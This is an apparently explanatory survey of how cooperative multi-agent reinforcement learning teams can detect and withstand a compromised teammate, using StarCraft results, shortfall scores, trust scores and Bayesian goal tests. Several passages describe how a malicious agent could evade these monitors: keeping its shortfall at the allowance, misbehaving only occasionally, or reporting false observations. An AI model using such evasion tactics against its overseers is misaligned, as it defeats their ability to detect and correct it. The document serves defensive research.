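# Defending cooperative reinforcement learning teams against malicious members: estimating teammates' values and rewards, and training every agent as a possible adversary

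## How cooperative teams learn, and what a malicious member can do

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. An agent is any program that receives observations and chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a traffic signal, or a single soldier in a strategy game. The approach can work very well as long as every agent does its part, but it isn't guaranteed to work if one agent breaks down or if an intruder takes one over and turns it against the others.

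In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) studied how much harm one malicious member can do and suggested two defences. Agents could estimate their teammates' action values or reward functions and use the estimates to identify malicious ones. Or designers could treat every agent as a potential adversary during training, so that the others learn to react. They tested neither idea, but later researchers have developed both, and the resulting systems all use the same few concepts from reinforcement learning and game theory.

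### Rewards, values and the shared problem

In the single-agent case, at each time step the agent faces a situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a number, called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. A policy can be deterministic, giving one action for each situation, or stochastic, giving a probability for each action. In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy.

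The agent should collect a high total reward over a whole run (an episode), which may mean accepting a poor reward now for a better one later. Most algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

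The action value, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent with correct Q-values for the best possible play would have no need to plan ahead, since it could simply take the action with the highest value. Q-learning is the classic way to estimate these numbers from experience. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. The algorithm then corrects its old estimate:

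$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

The new value is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresher one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the fresher estimate. If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best next action has value 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the fresher estimate is 5.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the stored value rises from 4 to 4.15. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these estimates converge under mild conditions for a lone agent that observes the full state. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of values with a neural network.

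In a team, the value of one member's action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The natural quantity to learn is therefore the joint action value, which is the total future team reward expected after a given combination of all agents' actions. This is difficult to learn because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every situation.

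The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, mercifully shortened to Dec-POMDP. In Amato's definition it consists of:

- a set of agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states, with probabilities for the next state given the current state and the joint action;
- one reward function, which depends on the state and the joint action and is the same for everybody;
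- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a time limit or a discount factor.

Each agent acts only on its own observations. A single observation may leave out a great deal, so the policy generally takes the agent's whole history of observations and actions as input. The problem is extremely hard because each agent has a private view, but the outcome depends on all the agents' actions. Amato describes the worst-case complexity of an exact solution as essentially doubly exponential, and practical methods use approximations.

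A plain Dec-POMDP assumes that all agents share a single reward function, so it cannot represent a malicious member who pursues a different goal.

### Training together, acting alone

Most cooperative systems use centralised training, decentralised execution. The agents train in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use anything the simulator contains, including the true state and every agent's observations, actions and policy. After training, each agent acts on its own history. Amato calls this by far the most popular form of MARL, but says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it.

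Designers usually plan for little or no communication between deployed agents, because real channels have limited bandwidth and sending messages uses resources. In theory, an agent should often ask its teammates what they see or what they are about to do. Amato explains that if messages were instant, noiseless and used no resources, the best policy would be for every agent to share every observation at every step, and the team could then act like a single agent.

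A second obstacle is that a malicious teammate can send false messages. A message is formally a kind of action, so whoever controls a member's actions can also control what it reports, and an agent that suspects its neighbour gains little by asking it.

Three training algorithms recur in the work on defences. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives each agent a network that estimates the values of that agent's actions. A mixing network combines these into one joint action value. Its weights cannot be negative, so a rise in any agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and together the picks form the joint action with the highest learned value. After training, the designers discard the mixing network.

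MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, is the policy, and another, the critic, estimates values used to update the actor. In the original version, from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), each agent has its own critic, which receives all agents' information during training, and an actor that uses local observations. Because the critics are separate, agents can have different and even opposed rewards, so the method is a convenient starting point for adding a hostile agent to the simulator.

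MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) also trains local actors with a central critic, but it clips each update to limit how much one batch of experience can change a policy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reported that MAPPO achieved competitive results on four cooperative benchmarks with little tuning. In the 2026 edition of his textbook, Amato still ranks some form of MAPPO as the most widely used method with a central critic and says that MADDPG is no longer widely used.

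Defenders have more information during training than during execution. In the simulator, the designers know exactly which agents are malicious because they put the adversary there. Once the team is deployed, each agent can rely only on its own history.

### The threat at deployment

In this literature, an adversary is a team member whose actions no longer serve the team reward, because it has failed or because an attacker has gained control of it. An attacker can control the member's actions directly, or leave its policy unchanged and corrupt its observations with adversarial examples, which are small changes to the input that make its neural network choose a bad action.

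Controlling an agent directly gives an attacker more power than falsifying its observations, because the attacker can order any action that a false observation could provoke. But Lin and colleagues found the two attacks almost equally damaging in StarCraft. Teammates may be unable to tell them apart, since in both cases an agent starts acting harmfully for no visible reason.

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who selects one team member at the start of an episode and can replace that member's actions at will until the episode ends. (In distributed computing, a Byzantine failure is one in which a component may behave in any way.) The attacker cannot switch to a different member during the episode. The other agents do not know who the adversary is. They had every kind of information during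 training, but during the attack they have only partial observations and their policies stay fixed.

When a policy is fixed, the network's weights no longer change, so the agents do no further learning. Their behaviour can still change a great deal, because the policy takes the history as input, including whatever the agent has seen its teammates do. A network can thus learn in the simulator to treat a teammate differently after that teammate has wandered off in the middle of a battle, and still do so once its weights are frozen.

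Other parts of the threat model are simplifications. Li and colleagues assume one vulnerable member per episode, and regard several adversaries, or an adversary who attacks only occasionally, as straightforward extensions. That seems optimistic for the occasional attacker, because an adversary who cooperates for most of the episode gives its teammates very little evidence that it is malicious.

A malicious member can also corrupt the team during learning. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) showed in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that one adversary in a network of agents that learn by exchanging estimates can steer all the others into maximising its objective instead of their own.

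### The worst case

A robot with a broken sensor may act more or less at random, whereas a worst-case adversary acts to make the team reward as low as possible. Designers usually analyse the worst case because it gives a lower bound on the team's expected reward. If a team still earns 12 points on average against the worst that a given member can do, it will average at least 12 against any other misbehaviour by that member.

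With a worst-case adversary the problem becomes a zero-sum game, a game in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The loyal members receive the team reward, and the adversary in effect receives its negative. Write $\pi$ for the policies of the loyal members, $\hat{\pi}$ for the adversary's policy and $J(\pi,\hat{\pi})$ for the expected discounted team reward when they meet. The min-max value is then

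$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat{\pi}}\ J(\pi,\hat{\pi})$$

Some authors call this max-min or maximin, which matches the order of the symbols. Read from the outside in, the expression describes a team that commits to its policies and an adversary that then finds the most harmful reply. The team wants the policies for which that reply does the least harm.

Suppose two robots must each go through a left or a right door, and the team earns 10 if they choose the same door and nothing otherwise. Robots that train together might both learn to go left and earn 10 every time. If an adversary then controls the second robot and the first keeps going left, the adversary goes right and the team earns 0. If the first robot instead chooses its door by tossing a fair coin, the team earns 5 on average whatever the adversary does. No other policy guarantees a higher average, so the min-max value is 5.

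In the toy example, the first robot had to randomise to be safe. Amato notes that an ordinary Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, but Li and colleagues point out that an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist once the team includes an adversary. If the second robot is loyal and goes left as it learned to, the coin-tossing robot earns the team 5 when it could have had 10. A robot with some way to tell whether its partner is loyal could do better than either fixed policy. It has no evidence to use in a single round, but over many rounds it can use its partner's behaviour.

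To measure any defence, researchers need a worst-case adversary to run against it. Because the loyal members' policies are fixed, the search for one reduces to a single-agent learning problem, for which standard algorithms exist. In a team of five with one corrupted member, for example, four frozen networks choose the loyal members' actions, and they always respond to the same history in the same way, or with the same probabilities. The attacker can therefore treat those networks as part of the environment and train a single agent to maximise the negative of the team reward. Lin and colleagues did this with a DQN. Li and colleagues use the same reduction to prove that a worst-case adversary exists for any fixed set of team policies.

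The attacker does not need access to the inner workings of its teammates' networks for this, only the chance to play against them many times. A worst-case attack exists, but a learning algorithm may not find it, because it can get stuck or stop too early. The team's expected reward under a trained attacker is therefore only an upper bound on its expected reward under the worst attack, and almost any defence will look good when tested against a weak attacker.

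The reduction also fails when the loyal members are still learning. In min-max training, the team maximises its reward while a simulated adversary minimises it. Each time one side improves, the other side's environment changes, so the best policy for each side keeps changing.

### Where researchers test their defences

Three families of simulated tasks recur in the experiments. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues introduced in their QMIX paper, consists of small battles where each agent commands one unit using local observations and the game's built-in AI commands the enemy. Level-Based Foraging is a grid world where agents of differing strength collect food, some of it too heavy for one agent to take. The multi-agent particle environments are simple worlds where point-like agents move around, for example to reach landmarks or chase one another.

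All of these are games, and results on them generalize less well than one might hope. Amato describes SMAC as nearly fully observable, which makes it a weak test of agents meant to act on partial observations. He also cites a meta-analysis by Gorsane and colleagues of 75 cooperative MARL papers. Most used a single environment, a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and scores for the same algorithm on the same SMAC maps differed substantially between papers. A gap of a few points between two defences in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

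## The StarCraft study that proposed both defences

Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on a SMAC map called 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight hand to hand. The team's agents learned with QMIX. The attacker corrupted one of the team's Stalkers, called the victim, and Lin and colleagues played 500 games with each method of choosing the victim's actions.

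According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), each agent in the benchmark sees the position, health, shield and type of any living unit within a distance of nine. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack enemies within a distance of six. A battle ends when one side has no units left or when time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. By default, the team earns points for all the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and the benchmark scales the total to a maximum of around 20.

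2s3z is one of the easy maps. QMIX won a median of 99% of its test games there, and a crude script that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy won 90%. So a team with five working units can win without playing especially well.

### What one bad Stalker costs

With one bad unit the picture changes completely. These are the averages that Lin and colleagues report, with the win rates also converted into games:

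| How the victim's actions are chosen | Team reward | Win rate | Games won out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal QMIX policy | 20.00 | 99.8% | 499 |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% | 17 |
| Learned worst-case policy | 9.39 | 0% | 0 |

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues give the normal win rate as 98.9% instead of 99.8%. The lower figure cannot come from a single test of 500 games, because 98.9% of 500 is 494.5. It may come from a different run or be a mistake. The conclusions are the same either way.

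The team collects points for damage even in battles that it loses badly, so a reward of 9.39, though nearly half the normal figure, means a heavy defeat. In a later test on the same map, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, also gave an attacker control of one Stalker in a QMIX team. The team's average reward fell from 19.74 to 10.07. On average it killed 1.34 of the five enemies, down from 4.94, and lost 4.97 of its own five units.

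In the study by Lin and colleagues, random actions by the Stalker reduce the team's reward by 8.90 points, and the learned worst-case policy reduces it by only another 1.71. Designers therefore have a reason to want a defence even if they never expect an attack, because one broken unit can make the team lose almost every game. The difference in harm between a broken member and a hostile one would presumably be larger on a task that the team could manage with four members.

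Corrupting only the victim's observations did nearly as much harm as controlling its actions directly, so protecting an agent's controls, such as the link between its policy and its motors, helps little if its sensors are left exposed. A defence based on watching what teammates do has an advantage here, because it can be used without knowing whether an attacker has corrupted an agent's sensors or its controls.

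All of these figures describe QMIX in 2020, but newer algorithms don't seem to hold up better without a specific defence. Guo and colleagues also tested MAPPO, and its win rate on 2s3z fell from 100% to 0%. They played only 32 games per condition, so the true win rate under attack could be as high as about 9%, which would still be a collapse. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) reports a more recent test on the same map, in which ordinary MAPPO's win rate fell from 96% to 0% against an adversary that minimised the team reward.

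### A unit that runs away

The worst-case adversary, a compromised Stalker, left its team and hid. It did not use a cleverer tactic, such as blocking its teammates' path at the critical moment. Guo and colleagues saw much the same behaviour from their "traitor", which stayed behind while its teammates fought, then walked forward and died once they were all dead.

Hiding makes sense for a unit whose goal is a low team score. A hidden unit deals no damage, and it probably also exposes its teammates to more fire, since the enemy has one fewer target.

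The loss of one unit's firepower doesn't fully explain the defeats, though. On a standard SMAC map where ten Marines face eleven, Samvelyan and colleagues report a median win rate of 97% for QMIX. Guo and colleagues added an eleventh Marine to the team, and QMIX then won all 32 normal games. When an attacker controlled one of the eleven, QMIX won only two of 32. The ten loyal Marines had enough firepower to win, as the standard map shows, but they had learned to fight as part of a team of eleven and fought badly when one member behaved differently. At least on that map, a defence could improve the result a lot without repairing the corrupted unit. It is harder to say how much a defence could help on 2s3z, where the team loses one of only two Stalkers.

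A person watching a replay would quickly notice the deserter. Its teammates have a harder time, because an agent in SMAC receives no information about units outside its sight range. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a distant teammate from a dead one. An agent with memory could still infer a good deal, for example from seeing a Stalker at full health walk steadily away from the enemy before it went out of sight. But the agent has to learn to use that evidence, and training only with loyal teammates gives it no incentive to do so.

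Another reason not to read too much into how odd the behaviour looks is that the attacker trained against teammates who had no defence, so it lost nothing by being obvious. If teammates began to react to agents that leave the group, a newly trained attacker might do better by staying with the group and shooting at the wrong enemy.

### Estimating what a teammate values

Lin and colleagues did not test either of their defences or give an algorithm for it. An agent that estimates a teammate's action values would presumably check whether the teammate repeatedly chooses actions that are much worse for the team than others it had available. An agent that estimates a teammate's reward function would look for the goal that best explains the teammate's behaviour, which is a problem of inverse reinforcement learning.

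Either version needs a usable estimate, which is hard to get. A teammate's retreat could be a sensible reaction to an enemy that only the teammate can see. The agent also needs to know what its teammate just did. SMAC can include the last actions of nearby teammates in an agent's observations, but Samvelyan and colleagues left this information out of their experiments. Without it, an agent has to infer the action from changes in position and in the enemies' health. A joint value network trained only on loyal teams also gives unreliable values once a member misbehaves, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

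Reward estimation also has trouble with the unit that acts at random, because that unit pursues no goal and so has no hostile reward function to find. A detector that looked only for hostile goals could miss it, even though its team loses 483 of 500 games.

Then the agent needs a decision rule for how much evidence is enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a teammate is compromised in one game in 1,000, and that the rule always detects this but also flags a loyal teammate in one game in 100. Over 1,000 games, the rule would produce one correct alarm and about ten false ones, so an agent that receives an alarm should still think its teammate is probably loyal. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the false alarms, but the team may lose the battle in the meantime.

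Finally, the agent needs a way to respond to a traitor. Units in SMAC can attack only enemies, so the team cannot remove the traitor and can only change its tactics. Agents trained in the ordinary way have never practised this. Even if a designer told them which unit was the traitor, they couldn't use the information, because nothing in their training connected it to a change in tactics. A detector therefore doesn't protect the team unless the loyal members also learn how to fight with one unreliable unit. The other proposal of Lin and colleagues is a way to teach them this.

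### Training with every agent as a suspect

Designers who treat every agent as a potential adversary first have to choose which agents are adversarial in a given training battle. One of the five members, drawn at random, could turn hostile in each battle. Alternatively, each agent could prepare for all four of its teammates to be hostile at once, which on 2s3z would leave it facing five enemies more or less alone. An agent trained only for that case would have little reason to cooperate. Even with one adversary at a time, the designers have to decide how often it appears. If it appears in every battle, the team never practises with five loyal members and may lose some of its 99.8%, but if it appears very rarely, the team gets little practice at coping.

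The designers also have to choose how strong the adversary is. A random adversary needs no training, but a worst-case one has to keep learning as the team improves, which can take a long time. Samvelyan and colleagues report that a single SMAC training run takes 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card. Training a new attacker after every change to the team would therefore take too long, so the two sides would have to learn together, and the attacker may then be weaker than it should be at any point in training.

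QMIX is an awkward starting point because its mixing network is built on the assumption that whatever raises one agent's value also raises the team's. The opposite is true for a member who profits from the team's losses, so the adversary would need to learn its values separately, outside the mixing network. The loyal agents would also remain as predictable as the robot that always goes through the left door.

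The attacks a team can withstand seem to depend largely on the kind of adversary it trained against, so practice against one kind may not prepare it for others. The best evidence comes from *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which reports 82,620 experiments with the algorithms MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. Policies that withstood noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, and the other two were more robust to disturbed observations. None of the tasks was StarCraft, and the setting was milder than a takeover because the adversary had only a 20% share in a single corrupted agent's actions.

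## Judging a teammate by estimated action values and rewards

Few researchers seem to have implemented Lin and colleagues' first proposal, in which agents judge each other by estimated action values or rewards. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) tested a trust score based on action values, which agents used to decide whose messages to ignore. Others have inferred the rewards of team members or opponents from recordings, but nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent used inferred rewards to catch a malicious teammate during an episode. Small examples with invented numbers can show how each version might work and where it would fail.

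### Adding up costly choices

For the action-value version, suppose that an observer has a critic for joint action values. At each step, the observer compares what a teammate did with the best thing the teammate could have done while everyone else acted as they did. The difference is the teammate's shortfall. If $a_j$ is the teammate's action, $a_{-j}$ stands for everyone else's actions and $b$ runs over the actions the teammate had available, the shortfall at step $t$ is

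$$d_t = \max_b Q(s_t, b, a_{-j}) - Q(s_t, a_j, a_{-j})$$

If shooting has a joint action value of 9 and the teammate instead walks away, which has a value of 7, its shortfall is 2. A teammate that picks the best available action has a shortfall of 0.

One bad choice proves little, so the observer keeps a running score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + d_t - 1)$$

The score starts at 0. At each step, the observer adds the shortfall and subtracts an allowance of 1 for honest mistakes. The score cannot go below 0, so a teammate cannot build up credit by behaving well at first. The observer raises an alarm when the score reaches 4. This is a form of the cumulative sum test, which factories have long used to detect machines drifting out of adjustment. The allowance and threshold here are arbitrary, chosen for illustration.

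| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate A: shortfall | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Teammate A: score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 (alarm) | |
| Teammate B: shortfall | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Teammate B: score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Teammate B makes one choice as bad as A's opening move, but its score never passes 1.

Adding up shortfalls makes sense because, with a perfect critic, they add up to the damage. Let $V(s)$ be the value of the best joint action in state $s$, ignore discounting, and suppose that everyone except the teammate plays their part in that best joint action. The value of what the team actually did is then $V(s_t) - d_t$. By definition, it is also the expected reward $r_t$ plus the expected value of the next state. On average, therefore,

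$$r_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) - d_t$$

When the observer adds this up over an episode, all the $V$ terms cancel except the first, since the team receives no reward after the last step. The expected team reward is therefore $V(s_0)$ minus the expected sum of the shortfalls.

This also shows how much the settings depend on the task. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft experiment, the worst-case Stalker lost its team an average of 10.61 points per battle. If the team and its critic had been perfect, the Stalker's shortfalls would have added up to the same average. Over a battle of, say, 50 steps, that is about 0.2 points a step, so an allowance of 1 would hide most of the damage.

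An adversary that knows the allowance can also exploit it by keeping its shortfall at exactly 1. Its score then stays at 0 while the team loses a point at every step. A smaller allowance limits this sabotage but leaves less room for honest mistakes and errors in the critic.

### When the critic is wrong

Suppose the critic overstates an honest teammate's shortfall, estimating it as 1.2 at every step. The score then rises by 0.2 a step and reaches 4 after 20 steps, causing a false alarm. An allowance of 1.5 would prevent this, but Teammate A's score would be only 2 after four steps, and the observer would not yet have caught it.

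Errors of this size are quite likely once a member misbehaves because, as Lin and colleagues note, joint value networks are trained on the assumption that every agent will choose its best action. A loyal team rarely leaves one Stalker alone at the edge of the map while the other four units fight, so the critic has been trained on few such states. The observer's value estimates are therefore least reliable when a member misbehaves, which is when it most needs them. The error affects the loyal members too. If a Zealot changes its tactics to cope with the desertion, the critic may score the change too low, and the observer may accuse the wrong unit.

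Another attack by Lin and colleagues gives a rough idea of the problem. They made the Stalker take whichever action had the lowest joint value according to QMIX's mixing network, instead of training an attacker. The team's average reward fell to 10.58, only about half a point lower than when the Stalker acted at random and more than a point higher than under the learned worst-case policy. Network error may not fully explain why this attack was weaker than the learned one. Even correct values measure the reward expected if everyone, including the Stalker, plays well from the next step on, whereas an attacker that intends to keep sabotaging the team has to plan several steps ahead.

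Even errors that average out to zero can push the score up, because the observer compares the estimated value of one action with the highest of several estimates. Suppose a teammate has five equally good actions, and the critic's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the five estimates will on average be 1.16 above the true value. A loyal teammate that chooses among the five independently of these errors will then have an average estimated shortfall of 1.16, which already exceeds the allowance, although its true shortfall is 0.

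QMIX also makes it hard to measure how much a teammate's action helps or hurts the team, because designers discard the mixing network after training. The individual networks that the agents keep only have to rank each agent's own actions correctly. If a Stalker's network gives 5 for shooting and 3 for walking away, the team does better when the Stalker shoots, but the gap of 2 does not mean two points of team reward. The mixing network might turn the same gap into a tenth of a point in one state and four points in another. Even an observer that kept the mixing network would lack one of its inputs, the true state.

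Even a perfect critic would give false shortfalls when a teammate reacts to enemies that the observer cannot see. A critic could learn to estimate values from the observer's own history, but it would have to learn how often good teammates retreat for no visible reason. A designer can avoid some of these problems by comparing a teammate's actions with predictions of what a loyal member would do, instead of estimating values.

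### A trust score for filtering messages

Piazza and Behzadan's agents compute a quantity very close to the shortfall. They work as a team to cover as much of a grid world as possible, sharing information over a common channel. Earlier research had shown that a self-interested agent can learn to send misleading messages over such a channel. To defend against this, each agent works out what it would have done in the sender's place and stops using messages from senders that repeatedly act differently.

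The method requires all loyal agents to have the same policy and keep their critics after training, and every agent to send raw observations instead of an encoded summary. To judge a teammate, an agent feeds the teammate's reported observation into its own critic, then compares the value of the best action with the value of the action it saw the teammate take. If the difference is above a threshold, it counts the action as inconsistent. The agent's trust in each teammate starts at 1. It rises after each consistent action and falls after each inconsistent one, by an amount that depends on the share of consistent or inconsistent actions so far.

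Piazza and Behzadan trained the cooperative policy with five agents for 6 million steps, then trained a self-interested agent against it for another 6 million. They tested the defence with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones. In the basic test, the trust score gave about the same coverage as a rival filter performing ideally. The rival filter is a neural network that learns to recognise abnormal messages, and it became ineffective once the cooperative agents trained further alongside the self-interested agent and changed how they communicated. The trust score needs no extra training, which is a practical advantage.

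The shared policy largely solves the problem of equally good actions, because a loyal teammate will choose the same one as the observer would. But the observer judges each action by the observation that the suspect reports. A compromised agent that moves away from uncovered ground can report a false observation that makes the move look sensible. Piazza and Behzadan propose checking the reported observations with conventional filters, and they assume that a third party can verify each agent's location. How well the defence works against a careful liar depends on those checks.

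The published update rule also seems to restore trust quickly. With the multiplier of 3.7 that Piazza and Behzadan used, a teammate that acts inconsistently for the first time at step 10 loses 3.7 × 1/10 = 0.37 in trust, and its next consistent action adds 3.7 × 9/11, or about 3. A malicious member could therefore probably stay trusted by misbehaving only occasionally.

Their agents can also easily remedy the problem by ignoring the suspect's messages. Ignoring the deserting Stalker would not help, because it harms its team by being absent.

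All of these methods require the observer to see what its teammate did. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) analyses a team where this is impossible. A central controller plans everyone's actions, and the compromised members see the plan and secretly replace their own actions. The controller observes only the plan, the reward and the next state, so it cannot calculate a shortfall for anyone.

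Sun and Wang's learning algorithm looks for plans that still do well when compromised members replace their actions, without trying to identify those members. Sun and Wang measure its regret, which is how far the team's reward falls short of the best reward that any policy could guarantee against the worst attack. In theory, the expected total regret over $K$ episodes grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, so the bound on the average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

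But this covers only the attack that the team experiences. Sun and Wang also construct two one-step tasks that produce identical observations under the same attack. In at least one of them, the controller's policy stays vulnerable to a worse attack no matter how many episodes it plays, even though it has zero regret against the attack it has experienced. An attacker that holds back can therefore leave the controller with no way to learn how much harm a worse attack would do. A shortfall test has the same limitation, because an adversary that has not yet done any harm has no shortfall.

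### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The reward version of the proposal relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which takes observed behaviour and finds a reward function for which that behaviour is good. A defender can use this function to predict what the teammate will do in a new situation, perhaps before it has done much damage.

Unfortunately, many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, because every action is then as good as every other. Doubling all the rewards makes no difference to which action is best. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a subtler ambiguity known as reward shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and define a new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

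$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a long run, the discounted extra terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, because each step's $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next step. This total depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it, and the best policy for $r'$ is also the best policy for $r$.

Suppose $\Phi$ is a unit's distance from the enemy. The new reward function then appears to include a bonus for running away. But a unit that maximises this function will fight exactly as well as one that maximises the original team reward, because penalties at other steps offset the bonus. An observer that inferred this reward function would be wrong to take the bonus as a sign that the unit is malicious.

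Different goals can also produce similar behaviour. When Guo and colleagues flipped the sign of the larger rewards in StarCraft, the agents fled from the enemy. They now had a reason to avoid dealing heavy damage, and they also avoided dying because a dead unit collects no more rewards. To a teammate, this looks much like a worst-case adversary hiding. The behaviours clearly differ only once the battle is lost, when the worst-case adversary walks forward to die.

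Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a common way to choose among the candidate reward functions. It assumes that an agent follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so paths with higher reward are more likely but mistakes remain possible. It selects the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. This works well for imperfect agents, but it does not by itself remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping.

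### Testing two goals against each other

An observer that only wants to know whether a teammate is malicious may not need the teammate's full reward function. It could compare the hypothesis that the teammate maximises the team reward with the hypothesis that the teammate minimises it.

Suppose that at each step the teammate uses a softmax rule to choose between an action worth 1 to the team and an action worth 0. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{v/\tau}$, where $v$ is the value it places on the action and the temperature $\tau$ controls how often it picks the one it values less. At a temperature of 1, a loyal teammate chooses the action that is better for the team 73% of the time. A hostile teammate values the actions at −1 and 0, so it chooses the better action 27% of the time.

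Each time the teammate chooses the worse action, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of malice by 0.73/0.27, which is $e$, or about 2.72. If the observer starts with a 5% probability of malice (odds of 1 to 19), that probability rises to about 13%, 28% and 51% after one, two and three bad choices in a row. A loyal teammate makes three such choices in a row only about 2% of the time, but the observer still cannot be sure of malice because its starting probability was so low.

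The result depends heavily on the temperature. At 0.1, a single bad choice multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a loyal teammate that slips once looks almost certainly malicious. At 2, the factor is only 1.65, and the test becomes slow. A designer could estimate the temperature by watching loyal agents in the simulator, but those agents may make more mistakes in an unfamiliar battle.

Like the shortfall test, the reward test adds up shortfalls, but its credit for a good choice depends on how much the actions differ in value. With two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$, a bad choice adds $\Delta/\tau$ to the log odds and a good choice subtracts the same amount. In the cumulative sum test, an adversary can lower its score by waiting through steps where its choice of action makes no difference, but in the reward test those steps leave the odds unchanged.

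On the other hand, the odds have no lower limit. If a member behaves well for 20 steps with a gap of 1, its odds of malice are divided by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, and it would then have to make 20 bad choices before the odds returned to their starting value. This is a serious weakness if an attacker can take over a member in the middle of an episode. Any error in the value estimates also affects the reward test, because both hypotheses' predictions of the teammate's actions depend on those estimates. Some later systems train a neural network on simulated games to produce such a belief instead of calculating it from a formula.

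A teammate with a third goal causes a different problem, because the observer can mistake it for a loyal one. In Figura and colleagues' model, loyal agents maximise the average of all members' rewards, while the adversary maximises only its own reward, which it can alter to suit its purpose. Suppose that such an adversary chooses the worse action for the team in 8 of 20 steps, whereas a loyal member would do so only about five times. The 12 good choices still outweigh the 8 bad ones, so the estimated probability of malice falls from 5% to about 0.1%. The observer becomes almost certain that the teammate is loyal because the only alternative it considered fits the evidence even less well.

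A broken unit that acts at random chooses the worse action half the time, so its odds rise and fall without any trend. The observer can handle this case by adding a third hypothesis for random behaviour. It can also add hypotheses for other goals, but only for goals that someone has already thought of.

### Rewards inferred from recordings

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, used a longer list of goals in a simulated rescue team. Two agents, a Medic and an Explorer, searched a grid for victims and had to be in the same place to evacuate one. Wu and colleagues recorded 16 runs of 25 steps. After every action, they used Bayes' rule, as in the two-goal test, to update the probability of each possible reward function on a list for each agent.

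One list contained the true rewards, their exact opposite and a profile with no goals, which produces random behaviour. By the end of the runs, the opposite profile had a very low probability, and the true rewards were clearly distinguishable from the profile with no goals.

Both agents in the recordings were cooperative, so this encouraging result shows only that the method can clear a loyal member. Another experiment would be needed to show that it can catch a hostile one. An adversary with subtle aims would be a harder test than one with exactly opposite goals. When Wu and colleagues simulated an agent with opposite goals, it never searched for, treated or evacuated anybody, so such an agent would probably be easy to catch in this task.

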